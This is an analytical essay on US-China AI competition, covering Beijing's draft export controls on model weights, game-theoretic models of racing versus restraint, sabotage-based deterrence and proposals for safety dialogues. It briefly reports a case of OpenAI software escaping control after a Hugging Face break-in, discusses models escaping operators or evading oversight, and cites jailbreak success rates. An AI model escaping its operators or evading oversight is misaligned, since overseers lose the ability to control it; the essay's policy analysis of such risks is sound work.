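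*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Beijing gave Chinese companies more regulatory flexibility so they could catch up. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier, and the leadership's confidence returned, but the wider economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan could not say whether the renewed confidence or the weak economy would matter more.

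Since then, the signs have mostly pointed towards control. Xi called for new laws and emergency systems in July, and in early November China's top economic planning agency said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. At home, China has taken safety less seriously when it was further behind, which is evidence against the view that it will take safety more seriously as it falls further behind.

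### Open weights and non-state actors

Publishing model weights has served China well. Webster explains that open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, win goodwill and undercut the high prices of American companies. Publishing also helps Chinese companies get around the chip shortage, because they don't need enough chips to serve every user themselves. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in DigiChina that Beijing has a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap open models.

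Criminals can use open models too. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Xi endorsed open source and security in the same speech, and Webster thinks Beijing had not decided how to balance them. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the most capable ones can need hardware worth millions of dollars and the Chinese internet is closely watched. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely reason for a crackdown.

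By July, China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the best models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models private or inside China.

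On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out what they would catch:

- Training with at least 10^26 FLOP. No released Chinese model is known to reach this, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
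- At least two trillion parameters, or individual weights. Only four Chinese models qualify, including Kimi K3.
- A place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or how often people use the model. This could catch almost any popular model, and the draft does not name whose rankings count.

The draft would also ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November.

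The commerce ministry justified the draft much as Bessent justified the AI dialogue. Its spokesperson cited the risk that non-state actors would use the technology against critical infrastructure, and said the controls would keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry also has other motives. China has used this list in recent years to turn its dominance in materials such as rare earths into leverage. The new entries also protect chip designs and cover technology for minority languages, which is unrelated to the risk from non-state actors.

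It is unclear how much the rules would do to keep dangerous models from criminals. The ministry promises streamlined procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences, and weights that are already public stay public. The size thresholds would also miss the models that CrowdStrike worried about, since DeepSeek has released nothing above two trillion parameters. Only the vague top-ten test or the ban on attack tools could cover them.

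Chinese companies are already responding to Beijing's draft before the text is final. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI weakened the hacking abilities of recent models before release, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. Washington could not have asked for these changes in September without seeming to attack China's AI industry.

### Dialogues and promises that failed

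Sceptics of any deal point to China's past behaviour. During Xi's state visit to the United States in 2015, both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help their companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat now at the research institute GovAI, calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable. Because it covered only theft for that purpose, whether a hack broke the agreement depended on the hacker's motive, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. Kimmel sees this as a warning for AI, where each side is already accusing the other of bad intentions.

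China also suspends talks to protest about unrelated matters. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended dialogues on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change. In early 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's armed forces did not take the American defence secretary's call on a crisis line. Military talks have since resumed, but an AI channel that closed during a dispute over Taiwan would be unavailable when both sides needed it most.

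In arms control, by contrast, the main complaint is that China refuses to sign agreements. McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term, says that leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that Soviet concessions to the United States in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's behaviour is stronger evidence than the word "struggle", which party writers use for almost any contest. Kimmel thinks China is racing to match the American nuclear arsenal so that it does not have to negotiate from behind, and sees the same approach in AI.

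McGuire also says that China has a poor record of keeping the arms-control commitments it does make, but the essay names no broken treaty. Broken treaties would be a more lasting danger than refusals to sign, because a country that rejects limits while it is behind may keep them once it has caught up.

### Is the concern about safety "performative"?

Some sceptics doubt that Beijing cares about AI safety at all. The charge that its concern is "performative" comes from The Economist of 9 May 2026, which was paraphrasing Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official. The magazine quotes him directly as saying that the Chinese do this "to make the Americans look bad".

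There is evidence for this. The Economist noted that the documents for DeepSeek's V4 model omitted safeguards common in American labs. In Geneva, China's delegates would not discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the talks. Beijing also has little to lose by talking about safety. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American proposals for AI safety talks "the cold shoulder", then saw no major downside to including the subject. That initial reluctance is hard to reconcile with McGuire's claim that China has long sought such a dialogue as a way to gain access to American technology.

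But Xi also raises these risks when speaking to Chinese officials. At an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, Xi urged self-reliance in chips and also called for AI laws and risk monitoring, according to a state-media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At another in January 2026, Xi warned that new technology must not "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. State media publish these summaries, so foreigners read them, but officials also treat them as instructions. The October draft would make Chinese companies lose foreign business, so it is probably not just for show. Beijing's concern about hackers, weapons knowledge and technology leaking abroad looks real. Its concern about AI escaping human control is newer and has produced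 few rules so far.

### Agreements China has kept

Some of China's commitments appear to have held. There is no public evidence that it has broken the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, though outsiders could not easily detect a violation. The 12-month truce on tariffs and rare earths that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025 was still in place the following August, despite disputes that summer over AI models and new Chinese export controls on two American rare-earth companies. The truce has lasted partly because each side can hurt the other by ending it. China has also declared no nuclear tests since it announced a moratorium in 1996, although it never ratified the treaty banning such tests and the United States has accused it of conducting small ones in secret.

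The most instructive case is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under it, China agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. A few years later, global emissions of the gas unexpectedly rose. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, so they didn't need permission to inspect Chinese factories. Beijing cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A secret AI training run couldn't be detected this way, because it releases no gas for foreign stations to sample.

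## Why would two rivals accept limits at all?

A common objection to any AI deal with Beijing is that neither country would keep it. On this view, both might be better off slowing down together, but each would do even better by racing ahead while the other kept its word. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "breakout" from an arms-control agreement on AI would be too easy, because a few months' lead could become permanent. Hunter Ash, a commentator unsympathetic to AI safety campaigners, wrote in 2026, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both to dispute them.

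Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to test the objection. A simple model can show which beliefs would make racing sensible and which would make an agreement hold, though it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

### A race with four outcomes

Suppose two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs are illustrative. Winning the race is worth 10 to a country, and a tie is worth 5 to each. If both hold back, each gets 6, because it keeps its present security and the benefits of ordinary AI. A country that holds back while its rival wins gets 0. If either country races, there is a probability q of a disaster, such as loss of control, that leaves both with −20.

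| What a country and its rival do | Average payoff | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 10(1 − q) − 20q | 7 | 1 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5(1 − q) − 20q | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −20q | −2 | −6 |

With a 10 percent chance of disaster, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 2.5 instead of minus 2 if the rival races. So both race and get 2.5 each, although both would have gotten 6 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Aschenbrenner and Ash have in mind.

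With a 30 percent chance of disaster, racing alone yields only 1. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does best by holding back too. But if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing, since it gets minus 2.5 instead of minus 6. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

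Racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint when 10(1 − q) − 20q = 6, or q = 0.133. Below that value, each country has a reason to break its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own.

### How dangerous must racing look?

Under the general rule in the LessWrong post, the switch comes at a disaster probability of 1/(1 + k), where k is how many times worse a disaster is than winning is good. Both are measured against the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. In the example above, winning alone adds 4 to the value of mutual restraint and disaster subtracts 26, so k is 6.5 and the rule gives 0.133 again. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. Ash's view that the risk would have to be "well north of 50%" is right only for someone who thinks the gain from winning and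 the loss from disaster are about equally large.

One reader of the post pointed out that a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The post's author replied that government leaders are not thinking about life extension yet, though company heads might be.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also arrives at an assurance game, but by a different argument. It starts from the assumption behind the case for racing, that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other military, and examines what else would follow. A rival that believed this would have reason to attack American data centres before the project finished. Losing control of such a system would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have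 the same overwhelming power over their own country, which undermines the aim of defending democracy. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts the case for racing should see the race as a threat to national survival and prefer mutual restraint.

This is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence to decide everything. But Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that any "non-negligible" danger produces a trust dilemma. At q = 0.1 in the worked example, each country would much rather see both hold back than both race, but each would still cheat. A trust dilemma arises only if the danger outweighs the gain from winning alone.

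Fear of a rival can make a government accept a risk it dislikes. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the Chinese risk to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if the technology became no safer.

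Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 30 percent and Beijing at 5 percent, Beijing's payoff for racing alone is 8.5, so it races. Washington expects this and races too, despite its fears. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, likewise concludes that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risk.

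Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think the perceived danger is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Biden administration's order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025 and, although China signed the Bletchley declaration, most of the other signs come from the United States and Britain. The Chinese government's worry about loss of control is recent, and outsiders don't know how likely its leaders think it is.

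### How much would the winner get?

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If winning alone were worth 8 instead of 10 in the example, the threshold would be q = 0.071, so a 10 percent risk would be enough to make an agreement stable.

In a fuller model by Roussel and colleagues, each country either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They derived that figure from surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses can still win, but its chances fall if its rival races. The main unknown is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

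Under these formulas, if two countries are equally capable and expect the winner to take everything, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, that threshold falls to about 0.8. More doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable also lowers it. For a country to pause while its rival races, catastrophe has to be almost 9 times as bad as a win is good.

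A lead makes the country ahead more willing to pause than its rival. Suppose one country has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. It will pause, even if its rival keeps racing, once catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The country behind will not pause until catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader slows down and the follower races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In this model, the American lead makes China harder to persuade than the United States.

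*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence that people cut corners when they are losing. Participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and people tended to respond to their opponent's previous move. The researchers found that competition drove these choices, not just an appetite for risk. However, volunteers in a simplified game are a poor proxy for China's leaders.

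The prize for winning the AI race may be smaller than it seems. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because the follower could steal the leader's model and protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that a better model does not by itself produce drones, which also need factories, minerals, energy and trained crews. But a lead that seemed overwhelming could still be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to a durable advantage.

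People who expect a large prize for winning the AI race usually base that view on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems took over AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability before the follower caught up. The disagreement is therefore largely about the speed of a process that no one has yet observed.

### Detection and trust

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries can keep an agreement if each is likely enough to notice when the other breaks it. In the earlier example with q = 0.1, secret racing yields 7 and restraint yields 6. If the rival discovers the cheating, which happens with probability d, it starts racing too and the cheater gets only 2.5. Cheating then yields 7 − 4.5d on average, which is no better than 6 once d reaches about 0.22, so inspections could deter cheating even if they missed most of it.

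The less dangerous the race looks, the more likely detection has to be to deter cheating. The required chance is about 53 percent at q = 0.05 and 80 percent if nobody fears a disaster. It also rises if detection comes later. If the rival discovers the cheating so late that the cheat can still expect a payoff of 5, the required chance is 50 percent. If the cheat can still expect more than 6, even certain detection would not deter cheating. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a harsher penalty for companies, in which customers abandon a developer whose disregard for safety comes to light, leaving it with nothing. In the worked example, a penalty that severe would deter cheating with only a 14 percent chance of detection.

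Detection also helps in the assurance game, as a source of trust. At q = 0.3, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 41 percent chance that its rival will do the same. At q = 0.2, that threshold rises to 67 percent. Public promises could provide some of this confidence, and Katzke and Futerman suggest conditional promises, in which each country commits to restraint as long as the other complies.

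Knowing more about capabilities may also raise the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can take risks to make up for a lack of skill. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The lower the winner's level of safety, the likelier a disaster. For two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 and safety levels between 0 and 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

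Halving the teams' enmity reduces those last two figures to 19 and 23 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Armstrong's result seems to contradict a newer one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hurt both. High risk rules out perpetual racing, as in the worked example, but hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams have no agreement to keep. Once there is an agreement, each party needs to know whether the other is complying. Officials should therefore care more about learning whether China is keeping to a limit than exactly how good its best model is.

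### What the simple game leaves out

Governments make decisions about AI repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier or harder. Abraham and colleagues modelled rounds in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, might or might not arrive. Each country develops it either carefully or fast, and one that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same from then on. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, the steady returns from careful development count for more, and cooperation can last. As AGI gets closer, the prize for developing it first comes to outweigh those returns. This suggests that an agreement is easier to reach years before a breakthrough than just before one. Cooperation also depends on careful development bringing greater returns in the meantime than a race between the two countries, and companies competing for customers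 might doubt that it does.

Countries also have options between racing and stopping. In the RAND model, both countries keep building AGI and choose only how much care to take, which is closer to pacing than to a ban. A country gains by accelerating against a careful rival when the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by the advantage of being first, exceeds its expected loss from the added danger, which both countries share. Suppose speeding up raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, and winning is worth 8 units more than coming second. The expected gain from speeding up is then 2 units, so mutual care is stable if the added danger gives each country an expected loss of more than 2 units.

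Neither the United States nor China is a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties face elections every few years and may choose what helps them win, even if it hurts the country later. Companies have their own reasons to hurry. An American president could sign a sensible agreement and find that Congress, the next president or an AI lab had no interest in keeping it.

Other countries could also matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few have the chips to reach the frontier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33 percent.

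The worked example also assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If a second project made disaster much more likely, a government that feared disaster might hold back even while its rival raced.

### The threat of sabotage

Threats, as well as trust, can make racing unattractive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that countries threaten to wreck each other's most dangerous AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A government that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. In the worked example, a credible threat would lower the 7 that a country expects from racing alone.

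Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rests on the vulnerability of AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that governments would be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project even without a doctrine. MAIM would add agreed warnings and limits to sabotage that might happen anyway.

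Critics doubt that the threat would work.

- It is hard to say when to strike. Hendrycks proposes acting when thousands of AI systems begin doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that this is almost the last possible moment and that laboratories will approach it gradually, with no obvious line to cross.
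- The rival's progress may be hard to see. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). MIRI adds that the scheme is circular, because a government is supposed to use threats to obtain inspections, but it needs inspections to know when to make a threat.
- Sabotage may only cause delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected just 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects on both sides but never stopped them.
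- The attacker might back down. Wildeford and Delaney recall that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to that.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well go ahead. That would be true if only one country had to stop. If both stop, each gives up its project but no longer faces a rival that has one, which is why mutual restraint is worth 6 in the example rather than 0.

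Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of these points. They say MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, depends on stopping a project in advance, so a government need not prove who carried out an earlier attack. Vague warnings can still deter, as they seem to deter cyberattacks on the American power grid. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Even a rival determined to continue would have to spend money protecting itself or choose less alarming methods.

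MAIM's defenders are right that critics hold it too closely to the nuclear comparison. Their answer on timing is weaker, because it relies on forecasts of something that has never happened, and MAIM fails if the process takes weeks. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. These activities are easier to see, but banning them would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

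The danger of escalation remains in either case. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. They warn that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a temporary measure that would push governments towards inspections they would otherwise refuse. Deterrence might have that effect, but a government that fears an attack also has a reason to hide its data centres.

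Two other RAND proposals aim to make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also calls for countries to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. If a country that fell behind in the worked example were guaranteed 3 instead of 0, then at q = 0.3 it would need to be only 22 percent sure of its rival's restraint, down from 41 percent. Resilience against a rival's AI would not protect either country from losing control of its own.

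## What can dialogue without bargaining achieve?

If the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, talks that require no concessions look useless, because each country would still gain by racing. Supporters of such talks reply that much of what makes AI safer is worth doing whatever the rival does. For example, a government that tests whether a model could help design a pathogen is mainly protecting its own citizens. American and Chinese specialists could help each other do this work well and leave limits on AI for later.

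### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and would treat one as a bonus. He expects each government to make its most important decisions at home, out of self-interest, but thinks talks between them can still make systems in both countries safer and let each government see what the other is doing about the risks.

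MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's word "parallel" and define it strictly. Neither government should adopt a test or hold back a model only because the other has agreed to do the same. They don't want the talks to aim even for shared norms. They disagree with Chris McGuire, who hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. They also think Paul Triolo's proposal to agree on red lines in areas such as cyber operations and biosecurity is too ambitious for the next phase. They say red lines might come later, once regular contact has restored a minimum of trust.

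In the worked example from the previous section, if better safety practice cuts the chance of disaster from 30 to 10 percent, each country's expected payoff rises from minus 2.5 to 2.5, even though both are still racing and neither has promised anything.

The same change also turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone can no longer sustain a pact. Making the race safer can therefore make a ban harder to keep. Sheehan's approach is still the better bet for anyone who thinks such a pact is unattainable, but people who think one is achievable have a reason to hesitate.

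### What the delegations would share

The talks would begin with a list of dangers. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, want the two countries to reach a shared understanding of a few severe risks that plainly threaten both, because their laws and cultures will lead them to disagree about many others. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest listing hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code that damages critical infrastructure. Each side would then explain how it looks for these problems before a model's release and what it does when it finds them.

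Much of the exchange would be about red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to find weak points. Knight and Singer would have the two sides compare how they set up these exercises, how they use other AI models in place of human attackers, and how they test a model that browses the web or writes code on its own. The two sides would also compare wet-lab studies, in which people with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory and researchers measure whether AI helps them make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than published papers would. They could also discuss laboratory security and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones.

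Knight and Singer would keep the results private, along with the exact methods each side uses to make a model misbehave and the biological knowledge that would make a model's help dangerous. On safeguards, delegates could discuss content filters and limits on use, which work from outside a model, but not methods that need access to its inner workings.

Sheehan expects the United States to learn something as well. China has spent four years building a system in which companies register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan thinks the United States could adopt parts of this system without the censorship. China can also contribute technically. Tsinghua CISS, the university institute where Xiao and Sun work, cites reports that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped bring OpenAI's escaped software under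 control after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

Sharing a test would lower the risk only if a laboratory then ran it on its own models and fixed the problems it found. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which one of DeepSeek's 2025 models gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time when testers used standard methods to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for similar American models.

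Some Chinese companies may lack a reason to spend time on safety rather than the knowledge to do so. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven areas of extreme risk. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his own company's. Chinese researchers could evidently do this work while the official dialogue was frozen. An exchange between specialists gives companies a reason to work on safety only if officials turn the lessons into rules.

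Knight and Singer offer gene editing as an example of this. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly altered twin babies' genes, hoping to protect them from HIV. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to offspring, and set up a national ethics committee. China's rules now resemble European and North American ones, "at least on paper". China gave up little by changing them, since gene-edited babies offered no strategic advantage like the one both governments expect from AI. The case is good evidence that Beijing will adopt foreign safety standards without a bargain when it has little to lose.

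### Who should be in the room

Since the United States and China sent mismatched delegations to Geneva in 2024, nearly every advocate of dialogue has had a view on who should attend. MacCarthy and Schonander would pair technical experts with senior officials who can speak for their governments. Asia Society doubts that either government can easily assemble such a team, because neither has an institution that combines the skill to evaluate models with authority over national security.

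Knight and Singer propose filling the gap with researchers who are close to government but outside it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Britain's AI Security Institute could talk to each side separately when relations are bad. Singer also recommends that American officials work closely with AI companies, which know their own models best and could warn a delegation before it revealed a trade secret. Officials would have to allow for the companies' commercial interests. Kimmel suggests that governments invite public comments on what the talks should cover, as Washington did for its new trade board with China.

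The actual US-China talks may have moved somewhat towards this model. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had been talking at a technical level and had heard each other's perspectives, but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. His description would fit a dialogue without bargaining, but it would also fit talks that were making no progress.

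### Confidence without trust

Sheehan does not expect either side to believe what the other promises. If Chinese officials say they take some risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans can't take their word for it, but they can ask which test the Chinese use and what happens to a model that fails it. People who have done the work can usually answer, unlike people who have only read a briefing note. In Sheehan's experience, a dialogue often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk.

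Dialogue of this kind can make each government more confident that the other understands the risks, which helps it predict the other's behavior even if the other's intentions remain unclear. A government that understands how a model could escape its operators has a selfish reason to prevent it, so its rival can expect somewhat more care from it than from a government that has never considered the possibility. In the assurance game described earlier, where each country holds back only if it expects the other to, a modest change in expectations can matter.

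Sheehan's other argument is that leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume there are none and race harder. That is plausible, but better information could also confirm their fears. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model over the previous year. An American delegation that heard the details might go home more worried, as might Chinese officials who asked OpenAI's regulators about the Hugging Face break-in. The talks would still help each government focus on the right risks.

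In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), some former American officials make a more hard-headed case for the talks, as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This should appeal to sceptics in Washington, but China would learn the same things about the United States, which would weaken that appeal.

### Safety methods that also make models better

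Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two kinds of leak. The first reveals how capable a country's AI systems are or where they are weak. For example, if a delegate lets slip that the AI running some infrastructure is easy to confuse, a rival learns where to attack. The second spreads know-how that helps a rival build stronger systems, and it is harder to avoid because safety and capability research overlap.

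Reinforcement learning from human feedback is their main example. People rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This makes the model less likely to do harm, but also better at whatever its owner wants, including military work. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to have helped researchers build models that can handle longer texts.

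Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Where the balance is worse or uncertain, the two sides can discuss general approaches to testing instead of the technique itself.

The principle is sensible, but the numbers are only an illustration, since there is no common scale for measuring safety and capability, and it may take years of use to learn how much a method helps with each. The calculation also depends on who already has the method. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish between research that advances everyone and research that helps one rival catch up. If the two countries discover the method together,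 both become 2 percent more capable and the gap between them stays the same. If American companies already use it, sharing it makes only China 2 percent more capable.

Bucknall and colleagues list two further dangers. Joint work could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also let a partner do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then judge four areas of research against all these risks.

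| Area | An example of joint work | What could go wrong | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security, or one side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government bends the standard to suit its own companies | Easier |
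| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | The tricks that bring out a model's best performance also improve it | Harder |

Methods for evaluating AI models can also help developers improve them. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers need techniques like this to find out the worst a model can do, but developers can also use them to build better products. Yet Sheehan, Knight and Singer would all like to begin with evaluations. Their rule of sharing how to run a test but not its contents reduces the conflict without removing it, because a good enough description of a test also gives a rival a target.

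Cold War history is encouraging up to a point. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that the two countries were already used to dealing with each other. The lack of such contact later hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, despite generally favourable circumstances. RAND takes this as a reason to start some form of engagement on AI early. Permissive action links did not make warheads more powerful, however, and RAND warns that AI safety technology often has other uses.

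Guest and Williams list technical subjects that can probably be discussed without revealing much sensitive information, including methods for noticing when a model behaves strangely, methods for stopping it from seeking too much influence, and tests of whether it could evade oversight. All of these concern loss of control. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities still pay little attention to that danger, and that proposals framed around it are unlikely to get far. Talks about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks looked more promising, but a detailed exchange on these subjects would reveal the most sensitive information.

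### Which topics have a chance

Jay Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial talks with China on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, and on value, how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks. Some of the topics came from an earlier list by Siddiqui and other researchers.

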